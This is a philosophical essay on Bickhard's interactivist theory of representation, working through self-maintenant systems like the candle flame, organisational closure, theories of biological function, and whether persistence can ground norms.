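# Recursive Self-Maintenance and the Interactivist Account of Representation

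## How representation could arise in nature

Interactivism is a theory of what representation is and how it began. Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist at Lehigh University, has worked on it since the early 1970s. According to the theory, representation is fundamentally a matter of anticipating how interactions with the environment will go, and it first arose in living systems, which must act to keep existing. A bacterium swimming towards sugar already has it in a rudimentary form. Most other theories begin with a relation between an inner state and what it stands for, often a causal link or a structural similarity. Bickhard thinks no such relation could have given rise to representation.

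### Falsehood in a physical world

A representation is something that is about something else, as a note on a fridge door reading "no milk" is about what is in the fridge. Its content is what it represents, in this case that the milk has run out. Bickhard's *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993) describes content as whatever makes a representation of a dog represent a dog, rather than something else or nothing at all. The note's truth value is whether it is true or false, and it is false if there is a carton of milk behind the juice. A norm is a standard by which something can go right or wrong. A kitchen clock that runs ten minutes slow is wrong by the standard of timekeeping, although its gears follow the laws of physics just as an accurate clock's do. Truth is also a norm, and Bickhard treats truth and falsity as the most basic norms of representing.

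A representation can exist and be false, and it is hard to see where that possibility could come from in a world of causes. Causal relations either hold or fail to hold, and physical events, taken simply as physical events, are never false. If a fox leaves a footprint in wet sand and a person takes it for a dog's, the mistake is in the person's judgment and not in the print.

Bickhard observes in *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation* that nothing represented anything moments after the Big Bang, whereas representation exists now, so it came into existence at some point. *The Interactivist Model* argues that a theory that cannot explain how representation began is therefore at best incomplete, and that a theory that makes its beginning impossible is refuted.

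Both premises have opponents. In *Giving Naturalism a Chance*, a defence of the theory, Bickhard's collaborator Campbell (2014) mentions panpsychists, who believe that everything has always had mental as well as material properties, and others who think that a mind produced the material world. Neither group will accept that representation had a beginning. The psychologist James Gibson opposed the other premise, holding that perception involves no mental representations, but his view doesn't rule out other kinds of representation, such as fridge notes and spoken falsehoods. Anyone who accepts the usual history of the universe and thinks that people are sometimes wrong will find the premises hard to reject. They establish only that representation began, and leave open whether it is more than a convenient description of certain physical arrangements.

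### Whether anything new can emerge

Bickhard aims for the stronger conclusion that representation is emergent. Something new emerges when it arises from the organisation of things that individually lack it. Campbell gives the example of a pan of water heated from below, which forms a regular pattern of roughly hexagonal convection cells, known as Bénard cells, at its surface. Nothing in the cold water had that pattern, and it disappears when the heat is turned off.

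The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that emergence of this sort never brings any new causal power. Suppose that a thought causes an arm to rise. The thought depends on an arrangement of physical particles, and those particles, interacting in that arrangement, are already enough to raise the arm. The thought is therefore either redundant or an additional cause that physics leaves out. The second option means that some physical events have causes outside physics, so the physical world is not causally closed. Few naturalists will accept that, which leaves them with the conclusion that the thought does nothing.

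Bickhard considers this argument valid but denies its assumption that causal power belongs to particles and that organisation is only the setting in which they act. He replies that contemporary physics has no particles in the required sense, only quantum fields. What physicists call particles are excitations of those fields that come in whole units. A guitar string similarly vibrates only in certain whole-number patterns, which does not mean that its sound is made of particles. Fields are extended, organised processes, and a process confined to a point makes no sense. If organisation affects what happens at the lowest level, there is no general reason to deny that it does so at higher levels.

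This reply shows less than Bickhard claims. A defender of Kim can restate the argument in terms of fields, saying that the fine-scale state of the fields is enough to raise the arm and leaves nothing for the larger pattern to cause. To answer this, Bickhard has to show that large-scale organisation makes a difference that a complete fine-scale description omits, and the absence of particles does not show that. He also acknowledges a few rival readings of quantum field theory, though he regards a process reading as the overwhelming consensus. Much of the rest of the theory does not depend on this metaphysics. Whatever the world is ultimately made of, a flame goes out in a sealed jar because burning depends on a supply of air.

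Norms face an older obstacle, which philosophers trace to David Hume: no "ought" follows from an "is". Bickhard sets out the usual reasoning. If an argument's premises contain only factual terms, any new term in its conclusion must be defined using terms already available. Replacing each new term with its definition then leaves a conclusion that contains only factual terms.

He objects that some definitions do not permit this replacement. In David Hilbert's axioms for geometry, "point" and "line" get their meaning together, from relations such as that two points determine exactly one line. Logicians call this implicit definition, and it provides no phrase to replace "point". A technical rejoinder is Beth's theorem, which shows that in standard first-order logic whatever can be defined implicitly can also be defined explicitly. Bickhard answers that the theorem guarantees only that both definitions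 pick out the same things, and that implicit definition is stronger in some other logical settings.

Even if that is right, it establishes little. Hilbert's axioms contain no "ought" either, and a term may be untranslatable without being normative. Bickhard concedes that the point shows only that a familiar proof that norms cannot be derived from facts fails, not how to derive them. He looks for that positive account in thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy flow.

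### Two ways of lasting

Bickhard starts from the view that the world consists of processes, so change is normal and persistence needs explaining. If the world instead consisted of things that stay as they are unless disturbed, change would need explaining. He supports the process view with the history of science. Chemists once explained fire by a substance called phlogiston and heat by another called caloric, and physiologists explained life by a vital fluid. Scientists now explain all three by processes, namely combustion, random molecular motion and self-sustaining chemistry. Bickhard thinks the study of the mind is the last field to make this change.

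Many processes end on their own, as a fall does when the rock lands. Bickhard divides those that last into two kinds, based on what happens when they are cut off from their surroundings.

An atom has energy-well stability, which means that it keeps its organisation until enough energy arrives to disrupt it. It is like a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which rolls back after a nudge and leaves only if pushed hard enough to clear the rim. An isolated atom can persist for as long as the universe has existed, without any help from outside.

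A far-from-equilibrium process ends when it is isolated from its environment. Equilibrium is the state in which differences of temperature, pressure and concentration have evened out, as when a cup of tea has cooled to room temperature. A far-from-equilibrium process exists only while such differences continue, so it needs a steady flow of energy or matter. Examples include convection cells in a heated pan and a chemical reaction in a vat that pumps keep supplied with fresh ingredients. If the pumps stop, any pattern the chemicals had formed disappears. Being open to the environment is part of what such a process is. The stove and the pumps maintain these two processes entirely from outside, whereas a candle flame's own heat helps to keep it burning.

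A norm has a good side and a bad side, unlike most physical distinctions. Positive charge, for example, is no better than negative charge. Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, proposes that the contrast between the two kinds of stability has the asymmetry a norm requires. A hard enough collision can destroy an atom, but nothing has to keep happening for the atom to last. A far-from-equilibrium process lasts only while certain things keep happening, so events divide into those that contribute to its continued existence and those that do not. This division is physical and does not depend on anyone drawing it. Critics press hardest on whether it amounts to a norm or is only a fact about causes and effects that people find easy to describe in the language of norms.

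### How the theory grew

Bickhard arrived at these ideas in nearly the reverse of their logical order, beginning with knowledge and working down to thermodynamics. His doctoral dissertation, completed at the University of Chicago in 1973, used the mathematics of abstract machines. As Bickhard recounts it, he considered two machines joined so that the outputs of each were the inputs of the other, and treated one as an organism and the other as its environment. The first machine's final state then depended on what the second was like, and the first had partly brought about its own inputs. In 1980 he added the theory's central idea, that an indication of a possible interaction can be true or false. He later illustrated this with a person who wants a beer in the middle of a forest, with no fridge there. An indication that the person could now open the fridge would be incorrect. His 1983 book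 with D. M. Richie replaced abstract machines with dynamic systems, because the machines could not capture timing. Bickhard did not ground the theory's norms in far-from-equilibrium processes until 1993. The publication list in his *Vita* (2016) includes the next two landmarks. *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science*, written with Loren Terveen and published in 1995, brought to those fields his attack on encodingism, the assumption that all representation is encoding. The fullest article-length statement of the theory appeared in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2009.

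In the preface to his most recent book, *The Whole Person*, Bickhard (2025) explains why his work covers so many topics. His original positions contradicted standard views in psychology, linguistics and philosophy, so he had to either give them up or rebuild the neighbouring subjects too. Lundh (2025), in the review *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons*, praises the result but objects that it has little to say about sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pain or hunger. The objection is fair and marks a limit of the account, though a theory of how something can be true or false of the world need not also explain what it is like to feel something. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, draw on Bickhard's work to argue that computation by itself gives a machine's internal states no significance of their own. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) follows Bickhard,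 among others, in tracing norms to the precariousness of systems that must be kept going.

The theory draws on pragmatism and on the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Pragmatism, the American school of philosophy founded by Charles Sanders Peirce, explains thought by its role in action. Bickhard calls his approach "roughly Pragmatic", and Campbell traces its conceptions of representation and error to Peirce's tradition. Piaget held that children build their knowledge of objects by acting on them. Bickhard adopts Piaget's account of how a child represents a toy block, recasting it in his own terms, but does not endorse all of Piaget's other views.

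### From persistence to truth

An explanation of how representation began must start with ingredients that represent nothing, and must not slip any representation in along the way. Bickhard's explanation is a chain of five claims. Each relies on those before it, but a reader may accept the chain up to some point and stop there. One can agree, for instance, that a flame helps to keep itself burning and deny that anything is good or bad for a flame. One can also accept that bacteria have functions and doubt that they represent. In outline, the chain runs as follows:

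1. Some far-from-equilibrium processes contribute to the conditions of their own persistence, as a candle flame does. Bickhard calls them self-maintenant.
2. Such a contribution serves a function for the process, and with function comes the simplest kind of success and failure.
3. Some self-maintenant systems switch between activities as conditions change, as a bacterium switches between swimming and tumbling, and so keep themselves self-maintenant.
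4. A system that starts one activity instead of another is thereby ready for that activity to proceed in certain ways and not in others. This readiness is an anticipation.
5. The activity will serve its function only if the environment is of a suitable kind. Starting it presupposes that the environment is of that kind, and the presupposition can be true or false. If the interaction then goes outside the range for which the system was ready, the system itself can sometimes register the error.

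## Self-maintenance and the candle flame

Bickhard's standard example for the first claim in his chain is the candle flame. The physics of candles is simple enough for a reader to check the claim step by step.

### How a flame keeps burning

A candle flame is a chemical reaction between gases. Europhysics News (2011) explains that a match held to a lump of wax will melt it but not set it alight, because solid wax gives off far too little vapour. But if someone blows out a candle and holds a burning match in the smoke above the hot wick, the candle relights. A candle can therefore burn only while something keeps turning its wax into vapour, which the match does at first and the flame does afterwards.

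Parts of the flame are hotter than 1,400 °C, according to Mobility Engineering's *Multiphysics Analysis of a Burning Candle* (2010). Some of that heat melts the wax around the wick. The liquid climbs the wick by capillary action, the effect that draws water up a paper towel, and vaporises near the top. The vapour then mixes with oxygen and burns, releasing heat that melts and vaporises more wax. This heat also keeps the gas above the combustion threshold, the temperature below which the reaction stops, so fresh vapour catches fire without another match. The hot gas rises by convection, carrying away carbon dioxide and water vapour and drawing in fresh air from below, which supplies more oxygen.

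The flame depends on some of these effects more than on others. In the late 1990s NASA scientists burned candles on the space shuttle, where warm air does not rise and no convection current forms. The flames were spherical instead of elongated, according to the National Candle Association's *The Science Behind the Flame*, but they still burned. Oxygen can reach them by diffusion, the gradual mixing of gases through the random motion of their molecules. But every flame needs heat. A coil of cold copper wire lowered over a candle flame conducts heat away so quickly that the flame goes out. The flame survives if the coil is already hot, so the cold coil cannot have put it out by blocking the air.

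### What counts as self-maintenant

A self-maintenant system is a far-from-equilibrium process that contributes to the conditions of its own persistence. A stronger word than "contributes" would exclude the candle flame, which makes neither its wax nor its oxygen. Convection counts as a contribution because it helps to bring oxygen in, even though a flame in orbit can burn without convection.

An atom fails the far-from-equilibrium clause because it lasts in isolation. The pumped vat of chemicals passes that clause but fails the contribution clause, because nothing the chemicals do keeps the pumps running. This second failure is less certain if the chemicals form a pattern. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) count both oscillating chemical reactions and the convection cells in a heated pan as self-maintaining, because the molecules'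 rotation makes up each convection cell and the cell determines which way its molecules rotate.

Bickhard's contrast between the vat and the flame holds only if "conditions" means the things a pattern needs, such as fuel, oxygen and heat, and not the pattern itself. Otherwise any pattern that coordinates its own parts would qualify, and the clause about conditions would exclude very little. A convection cell fits the narrower reading poorly, because it carries heat from the bottom of the pan to the top. This tends to even out the temperature difference that drives the cell, and the stove has to keep restoring it. A flame draws in air and melts the wax that fuels it, so it meets both clauses.

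A living cell also passes both, and it does more than a flame because it makes the parts that maintain it. Its membrane keeps the substances it needs at workable concentrations. Its proteins soon break down, and the cell builds replacements using its DNA as a template.

The definition also requires a way to identify what "it" is. The flame is self-maintenant but the candle is not, since a candle can last for years unlit but burns away within hours once lit. Bickhard points out that a flame has no clear boundary and that its atoms are always changing. If someone carries the candle across the room, even the air flowing into the flame is different. The definition concerns the persistence of a certain organisation of burning, which lasts through these changes.

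### What the flame lacks

A candle flame can only burn. When the wax is gone, the flame goes out because it cannot switch to another activity that might get it more wax. A draught bends it and a longer wick makes it taller, but these are changes in how it burns. A grass fire can reach new fuel, but only by burning, so at the edge of a wide river it has no other way to reach the grass on the far side.

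Bickhard therefore places the flame at the bottom of a graded hierarchy of autonomy, his term for a system's ability to use its surroundings to help maintain itself. Systems higher up, such as bacteria, can switch between activities when conditions change. He holds that whatever helps a flame persist serves a function for it, though some of his closest allies disagree.

### Closure and differentiated parts

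Mossio and colleagues acknowledge Bickhard's influence and agree with him that functions depend on how a system maintains itself now. But they argue that earlier versions of this idea, including his, did not set precise limits on what has a function, so they propose two requirements.

A candle flame has organisational closure, a circular dependence between a large-scale pattern and the small-scale events that produce it. Reactions between molecules produce the flame, and the flame maintains the conditions in which those reactions can occur. Mossio and colleagues think closure gives a system a norm, because the system must behave in a certain way or cease to exist.

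Their other requirement is differentiation, which they think the flame does not meet. A differentiated system produces distinct structures, in identifiable places, that contribute to its maintenance in different ways. A cell's membrane and its DNA are two such structures. A flame contains many kinds of molecule, but in their view these all combine to produce a single pattern, which makes a single contribution.

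Under the resulting definition, a part has a function if it helps maintain the system's organisation, that organisation produces and maintains the part, and the system is differentiated. The heart meets all three conditions because it keeps blood moving, the body grows and nourishes it, and the body has other organs that do different work. Oxygen also helps keep an animal alive, but the animal does not produce it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful rather than functional. A candle's wick would fail the same condition because a candlemaker put it there.

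The demand for differentiation has a sensible motive. Saying that the heart's function is to pump blood distinguishes its contribution from those of the kidneys and lungs, which makes sense only where there are several contributions to distinguish. The definition also fits ordinary and scientific usage, since nobody assigns functions to parts of a flame.

A flame probably makes more than one contribution, though. Mossio and colleagues mention that it keeps the temperature up, vaporises wax and induces convection. The shuttle experiments separated these effects by removing convection while the heating and vaporising continued. To exclude the flame, Mossio and colleagues must therefore rely entirely on its lack of distinct parts, and say that a single structure produces all these effects.

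Later work in the same tradition made the closure requirement stricter. In *Biological Organization*, Bich explains the stricter requirement using constraints, which are structures that channel a process without being altered by it while the process runs. A pipe that carries water from a pond over a hill to a tank is a constraint, because the water would not reach the tank without the pipe and the flow does not change the pipe. An enzyme is also a constraint, because it holds molecules in positions where they react more easily and comes out of the reaction unchanged.

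Constraints wear out over longer periods, so something has to make and repair them. A system has closure of constraints when its constraints depend on one another for this production and repair. In the simplest diagram, constraint A is needed to produce B, B to produce C, and C to produce A. Energy and raw materials still come in from outside, and only the dependence among the constraints forms a closed loop. An enzyme is part of such a loop because the cell that makes it relies on the reactions it speeds up. A pipe is not, since the water it carries doesn't help make or repair pipes.

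Bich denies that hurricanes and whirlwinds have closure in this stricter sense, because they do not produce their own components and external conditions largely determine what they do. If the same is true of flames, they would now lack closure as well as differentiated parts, whereas in 2009 they were said to have closure and lack only differentiated parts. The stricter definition may well be better. But if the verdict on flames has stayed the same while the reasons for it have changed, it is fair to suspect that the verdict was reached before the reasons.

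### Gas leaks and panic attacks

The philosopher Justin Garson argues that organisational theories of function attribute functions to far too many things. Rider sets out this objection and the replies to it in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*. On Garson's reading of the basic theory, a trait has a function if what it does helps it persist, or helps it multiply across generations. One of his counterexamples is a gas leak in a laboratory that knocks out any scientist who comes to seal it. Knocking out the scientists helps the leak continue, but nobody would say that doing so is the leak's function.

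Garson's other example is panic disorder. Each panic attack leaves the person more nervous and changes the adrenal system in ways that make another attack more likely. The attacks therefore help to keep the disorder going, so they have a function on the theory as Garson states it, even though panic disorder looks like a clear case of dysfunction. A theory of function ought to distinguish functions from both dysfunctions and lucky accidents.

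Defenders of closure answer that both examples are mere cycles, in which effects feed back into their causes. Closure also requires the system to produce the structures that make the cycle possible. Rider cites an illustration from Mossio and Moreno, in which balls on a frictionless billiard table keep striking one another in a loop. The loop sustains itself, but it doesn't produce the balls or the table. Similarly, a gas leak doesn't produce the gas or the pipes. Bich makes the same point about panic disorder, in which the attacks reinforce a pattern of behaviour but the structures that generate it come from elsewhere.

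This reply works for the gas leak but less neatly for panic disorder, because the nerves and glands involved belong to a system that does have closure, the person's body. Defenders add that a subsystem of a closed system cannot have closure of its own, and that its parts have functions only if they contribute to the whole. On this view, a nervous system that signals danger when there is none is malfunctioning. That is the right answer, but reaching it requires a rule about wholes and parts in addition to the idea of a loop.

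### Whether closure depends on the describer

Cusimano and Sterner raise a different objection to the theory, whose defenders treat constraints as objective features of physical systems. They object that investigators can change how many constraints a system has, and how these are related, by redescribing it, and that nothing in the theory prevents the choice of description from being arbitrary. Their example is the candle flame, which they argue does achieve closure when analysed more thoroughly.

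Such a redescription might start with the cup of wax around the wick. Air streaming up past the candle cools the outer edge of the wax, which stays solid and forms a cup that keeps the molten wax near the wick and stops it running down the side. The cup hardly changes in the time a drop of wax takes to climb the wick, so it meets Bich's definition of a constraint. Over a longer time, the flame's heat hollows it out again as the candle shortens. The upward current is arguably another constraint, since it directs oxygen into the flame. The two structures are in different places and make different contributions. They also help to maintain each other, since the cup holds the fuel whose burning drives the current, and the current keeps the cup's edge solid.

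A defender can answer that the current is part of the burning and should not count as a separate structure. The definition does not settle this, and the same difficulty comes up inside organisms. Rider gives the example of a red blood cell. To someone studying the chemistry inside it, the cell is a stable constraint, while to someone studying circulation it is part of the flow that the arteries constrain.

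The flame example could show either that closure depends on the describer or that flames have closure and the theory's defenders were wrong to exclude them. To establish the first conclusion, which is more damaging, Cusimano and Sterner need two equally good descriptions of the same flame, only one of which includes closure. The convection current comes close to providing them.

Bich mentions their challenge and their call for more worked examples. He then traces how mammals take up and use glucose, listing seven processes and the organs, cells or enzymes that constrain each. This is good evidence that a mammal has closure, but it does not help show that a flame lacks it.

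Rider defends the theory differently, by treating closure as a theoretical model and not as a definition that separates living things from everything else. Rider compares it to the Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine that helps people understand how real engines work. Rider also draws on the biologist Richard Levins, who held that a model cannot be general, realistic and precise all at once. A model general enough to cover every organism will also fit some things that are not organisms, so Garson's counterexamples are to be expected. On this view, the test of the theory is whether it helps researchers. Rider describes work on breast tissue grown in a three-dimensional mesh of fibres. The researchers treated the cells and fibres as constraining one another, which allowed them to add or remove constraints and look for the effects.

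Rider's main target is Garson, but the proposal would also weaken Cusimano and Sterner's argument, because modellers may decide what to treat as fixed as long as the decision suits their purpose. The proposal keeps closure as a research tool but gives up much of what its proponents wanted it for. Mossio and colleagues wanted norms that are not arbitrary and that belong to the system itself, and a modeller's choice cannot supply those. Rider accepts that the theory's proponents mean to describe how living things are really organised, and that most of them have never explicitly said they are building models.

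### What this means for Bickhard

Bickhard could not accept a defence like Rider's for self-maintenance, because he is trying to explain how representation arose in a world that had none. Describing a flame already involves representing it, so if a flame were self-maintenant only under somebody's description, his explanation would presuppose representation.

His definition does not mention constraints, so applying it does not require counting them. The test is whether the flame's activity helps maintain the conditions the flame needs, and an experiment can settle that. The cold copper coil removes heat and the flame goes out, whether one regards the convection current as a separate structure or as part of the burning. One still has to choose whether to ask about the flame or the candle, but that choice does not affect the answer for either.

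Bickhard also doesn't need to deny that a candle flame has functions. Mossio and colleagues want a theory that assigns functions roughly where biologists do, so a flame with functions would be a problem for them. Bickhard wants a starting point for norms, and any starting point that is simple enough will probably look too simple to have them. His account is therefore not weakened if Cusimano and Sterner are right that flames achieve closure.

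Garson's gas leak is a more awkward case for Bickhard. The leak needs a gas supply to continue, and it helps to keep itself going by knocking out the scientists who could stop it, so it seems to meet both clauses of his definition. He does not require closure, so he cannot exclude the leak on that ground. He could accept it as another very low case, and to be consistent he probably has to. But the leak's contribution is an accident that depends on who walks into the room. Bickhard acknowledges that accidental contributions to stability pose a challenge, and he leaves his answer to another work.

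If flames and gas leaks both qualify, self-maintenance is common and cannot by itself explain what is special about living things, and Bickhard does not claim that it can. His argument depends on a real difference between a flame and a bacterium, which he looks for in the bacterium's ability to do more than one thing.

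## Whether self-maintenance gives rise to functions and norms

The second claim in Bickhard's chain is that a process serves a function when it helps maintain the far-from-equilibrium system it belongs to. A flame's heat serves a function for the flame because it melts more wax. The flame's light doesn't help keep it burning, so the light serves no function for the flame, even if it helps someone read nearby.

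Function in this sense is always relative to a system. Blood vessels that grow into a tumour serve a function for the tumour, because they feed it, but they harm the patient. So a process can serve a function without being good overall.

### From serving a function to having one

People also say that a part has a function when it isn't working. A stopped heart serves no function, but it is still supposed to pump. To account for this, Bickhard derives having a function from serving one through functional presuppositions, which are conditions that must hold for an activity to serve its function. The term does not imply that any part of the body assumes something.

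The derivation can start from the body's need for food and oxygen. Distributing them serves a function, and it requires a carrier, such as blood, to circulate. Circulation requires something at the heart's location to pump. Other processes in the body cannot serve their own functions unless the heart circulates the blood, so the heart has the function of doing so. If the heart stops, the requirement remains and the heart fails to meet it.

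Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, describe the same dependence as a loop. The heartbeat brings nutrients to the cells, and the cells' chemistry powers the heartbeat. They generalise this to a system of three processes, A, B and C, each of which can run only while the other two stay within a certain range. A dysfunction is then basically an unmet requirement, and its seriousness increases with the number and importance of the processes that depend on it. Heart failure stops everything, while mild short-sightedness in a monkey directly affects only the coordination of sight and movement, and the monkey may compensate by relying more on hearing.

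Because this account begins with serving a function, it also covers parts that contribute to something they are not specialised for. Leg movements help circulate the blood, which is why passengers who sit still through a long flight can develop clots. The calf muscles therefore serve a function in circulation, whether or not pumping blood counts as a function of the calf.

Dialysis is a harder case. When a patient's kidneys fail, a machine filters the blood. The body still needs clean blood, but it doesn't need the kidneys to clean it while the machine runs. If a part has only the functions that the body currently requires of it, the kidneys seem to have lost theirs. A doctor would say that they have a function and cannot perform it. Bickhard ties the presupposition to a particular part or location, which may give the doctor's answer, but it is unclear why the location should matter once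 something elsewhere filters the blood. Christensen and Bickhard allow that history has some role in explaining what it is to have a function, but deny that it explains function at the most basic level.

### Two identical lions

The main rival is the etiological account, on which a thing has its function because of its history of selection or learning. Kidneys have the function of filtering blood because ancestral kidneys filtered blood and natural selection preserved them for doing so. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander are the account's best-known defenders. It easily explains why a dialysis patient's kidneys still have the function of filtering blood, since no present failure can change the history of kidneys.

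Bickhard's objection uses a thought experiment from Millikan. A lion comes into existence by chance, identical molecule for molecule to a lion in the zoo. On the etiological account, the zoo lion's heart has a function because the lion has the right ancestors. The new lion's heart pumps just as well but has no function, because the lion has no ancestors. Millikan accepts this result. Bickhard points out that the two lions would behave in exactly the same way, so having functions makes no causal difference to a lion. He calls such functions epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no effects. A more realistic version of the problem arises whenever an organ first does something useful. On the etiological account, the organ has no function until selection has acted for long enough, even if it already does as much for the animal as it ever will.

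The best reply is that many respectable properties depend on history. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, even if it buys exactly what a genuine note would. Christensen and Bickhard consider the related defence that the etiological account cites causes, though distant ones, as many scientific explanations do. They answer that a history of selection may explain how a kidney came to exist, but if its function consists in having that history, the function has no consequences of its own. An etiologist can agree but deny that this matters, because we assign functions to explain why animals have kidneys and what counts as kidney failure. Christensen and Bickhard concede that their objection will trouble only those who think functions should be causal properties.

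Bickhard thinks so because he wants to build representation on function, and what an animal represents ought to affect what it does. If the new lion represented nothing because it had no ancestors, yet could stalk prey as well as the zoo lion, then representing would contribute nothing to the hunt. A biologist who only wants to classify organs has less reason to object to that consequence.

Mossio and colleagues also report Millikan and Neander's counterargument that a theory based on current contributions can identify what is useful, but seems unable to distinguish what a part is for from what it happens to do. A nose warms and moistens air, for example, but it also holds up glasses. Mossio and colleagues reply that a part's primary function is the one it performs in the most basic organisation that can produce and maintain it. Noses warmed air long before anyone wore glasses, so this usually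 gives the same answer as evolutionary history, although the definition doesn't refer to history. But when a part has stopped doing what selection favoured it for, etiologists say it still has that function, whereas Mossio and colleagues say it has lost it.

Bickhard also charges that the etiological account is circular. Selection can favour a new trait only if the trait is useful to the organism, and usefulness is already a norm. Etiologists therefore presuppose the kind of norm they set out to explain.

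An etiologist can answer that selection requires only that animals with a trait leave more descendants than animals without it, which involves no norm, and that "useful" is shorthand for this. On this view, the norm arises later, when a history of selection provides a standard that a particular heart can fail to meet. Christensen and Bickhard reply that this treats norms as separate from causal organisation, a separation their theory denies.

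That reply leaves them open to an objection. What they call usefulness is the same as serving a function. If it is normative, etiologists have presupposed a norm. But if etiologists can describe it as a plain causal fact, a critic of Bickhard can too, and then his account contains no norm either. So the charge of circularity succeeds only if contributing to persistence is normative.

### Whether the organisational account is historical too

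Mossio and colleagues expected to escape the problem of the lions by grounding functions in an organism's present organisation, through the closure of constraints. Artiga and Martínez (2016), in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, argue that the account does not escape it. They begin with traits that benefit the next generation. If a trait has a function only when it helps to maintain the system that produces it, then sperm has no function, and neither do the calls greylag geese use to stop their young from trying to fly too soon, because neither helps to maintain the parent. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, had answered that parent and offspring together make up a larger "encompassing system", which reproduction helps to maintain.

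Artiga and Martínez test this answer on the example of a donkey, taking the encompassing system to be its lineage. The donkey's semen is part of a loop only because earlier semen helped its ancestors to reproduce, which led to the donkey that now produces more. An etiologist would give the same reason for saying that semen has a function. It has this function whether or not this donkey's semen ever fertilises an egg, so the function is as epiphenomenal as any on the etiological account. They add that hearts have also kept the lineage going, and that the lineage keeps producing hearts. They see no principled reason to explain the function of semen by the lineage and that of hearts by the individual, so they conclude that the organisational account is historical throughout.

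They also object that a particular quantity of semen helps to produce later semen in other donkeys, but not itself. To close the loop, we would have to count the semen of many generations as a single scattered object, which they call outlandish.

Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, accept that their account is etiological in the philosopher Larry Wright's sense, in which a part has a function if it is there because of what it does. They deny that this explanation has to refer to the past. In a mammal, the heart helps maintain the lungs, which then help maintain the heart, and so on. Nothing goes back in time, so a biologist can describe this series as a loop only by treating the earlier and later heart as the same heart and ignoring when each contribution occurred. Closure is therefore an abstract pattern of dependence with no order in time. It takes time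 to observe, but once a biologist has described it, every constraint in it has a function, even one that acts only once in the history of life. Mossio and Saborido describe the donkeys in the same way, and leave open whether the semen of different generations is one thing or many things of one type.

The reply is persuasive for hearts. A donkey's heart will still exist an hour from now partly because that same heart is pumping now. But later semen is different material in a different animal, and it counts as the same trait only because of resemblance and descent, which is very close to what an etiologist means by a lineage. Explaining why this semen exists still requires history, even if a diagram of the process omits the dates. Artiga and Martínez therefore seem right about reproduction but wrong to extend the conclusion to hearts, which belong to a loop within a single body. Mossio and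 Saborido can no longer treat both kinds of trait in the same way, as they wanted to.

Sperm is less of a problem for Bickhard, since his definition lets a process serve a function without existing because of what it does. He needs only a system that sperm helps to maintain, and Christensen and Bickhard provide one by counting a species as a self-generating system held together by reproduction. One event can therefore serve a function for one system and help to end another. A Pacific salmon's spawning, for example, helps to maintain the species and contributes to the death of the fish.

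### Whether a fact about persistence can be a norm

The claim that the heart ought to pump seems to go beyond the fact that pumping keeps the body alive. According to the Humean argument, a conclusion drawn from facts contains only facts once we replace each new term with its definition. If "the heart ought to pump" means "the heart must pump if the body is to persist", then replacing the first with the second leaves only a claim about physiology.

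Bickhard answers that no phrase can replace an implicitly defined term. He thinks the Humean argument is much broader than its usual use suggests, since it would prevent any conclusion from containing anything new. He treats it as one more argument against emergence in general.

An implicit definition of normative terms might consist of linked rules, such as that a process succeeds if it contributes to a system's persistence and fails if the system requires its contribution and does not get it. But somebody could swap the labels and call every contribution to a system's collapse a success. The swapped rules would have the same structure, and an implicit definition provides only structure, so something else has to make persistence count as success. The physical difference between the two kinds of stability shows that certain systems need continual support, but not that their continuing is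 better than their ending. Even if normative terms cannot be replaced by factual ones, it does not follow that facts can ground a norm.

Kim's argument that a higher-level pattern has no causal power beyond that of its particles also threatens functions. Bickhard denies that there are any particles. He also argues that nothing would ever happen in a world of point particles alone, since two points have zero probability of colliding. If the particles acted on one another through fields, the fields' causal power would depend partly on their organisation, so organisation would itself contribute causally. Even if this reply succeeds, the normative side of Bickhard's functions looks epiphenomenal by the standard he applied to the lions. The heart's pumping keeps the body alive, and calling the pumping correct seems to add nothing to that. We could predict the same behaviour from a description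 that listed every contribution to the body's persistence without calling any of them a success. Bickhard can reply that the norm is nothing over and above the contribution and so has all of its effects, but then the norm is simply a fact about what helps a system persist.

Critics object that helping to maintain a system doesn't make anything good or correct. Christensen and Bickhard defend the word "normative" on the grounds that a contribution can succeed or fail in supporting the system, and that this makes a difference to the system and the world. But rain can also succeed or fail in filling a reservoir, and that doesn't make the rain subject to a norm. The "must" that Mossio and colleagues derive from closure is open to the same objection, since it expresses physical necessity, as when water must be cold to freeze.

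Christensen and Bickhard do answer the related worry that their definition is circular. They define a system as autonomous if it holds together and its processes do the work that keeps it together. Each condition can be met without the other, since a rock holds together without working to do so, and many processes do work without holding themselves together. This shows that the definition does not presuppose a norm, but it also makes it harder to see how a norm follows from it.

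Bickhard makes a modest claim in some places and a stronger one in others. In a note to *The Interactivist Model*, he says that contributions are measured against stability, which is not itself normative. Allen and Bickhard (2011), in *Normativity*, write that anything that helps to keep itself going "has a normative stake in its own existence", and they include the candle flame. But having a stake in something means standing to gain or lose by it, and nothing in the physics of a flame suggests that the flame loses anything by going out.

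The modest claim, that persistence provides a standard no observer has to choose, is easier to defend. This standard gives nobody a reason to care whether a system meets it, just as the rules of chess determine whether a move is legal without requiring anyone to play. Such a limited standard may be enough for Bickhard, who is trying to explain how something can be true or false, since a belief can be false even if nobody has a duty to correct it.

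Some philosophers doubt that even this much is possible without a community. In *Enactivism, action and normativity*, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015) draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein to criticise enactivism, a neighbouring approach that explains the mind through an organism's activity, for trying to understand norms apart from social practice. Wittgenstein argued that if whatever seems right to someone is right, there is no sense in calling it right. Many of his readers conclude that only a shared practice can separate seeming right from being right. Persistence separates them in one way, since an animal can do what seems best to it and still starve. But starving does not in itself amount to a mistake about anything, so Bickhard still has to show what a mistake about truth or meaning would be for a solitary organism.

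### Contributions made by luck

A headache sends an office worker to a pharmacy for painkillers, and while the worker is out a bomb destroys the office. *Rethinking Biological Functions* uses this case to show why random benefits are not functions. Bickhard's definition seems to imply that the headache did serve a function that day, because it contributed to the worker's survival.
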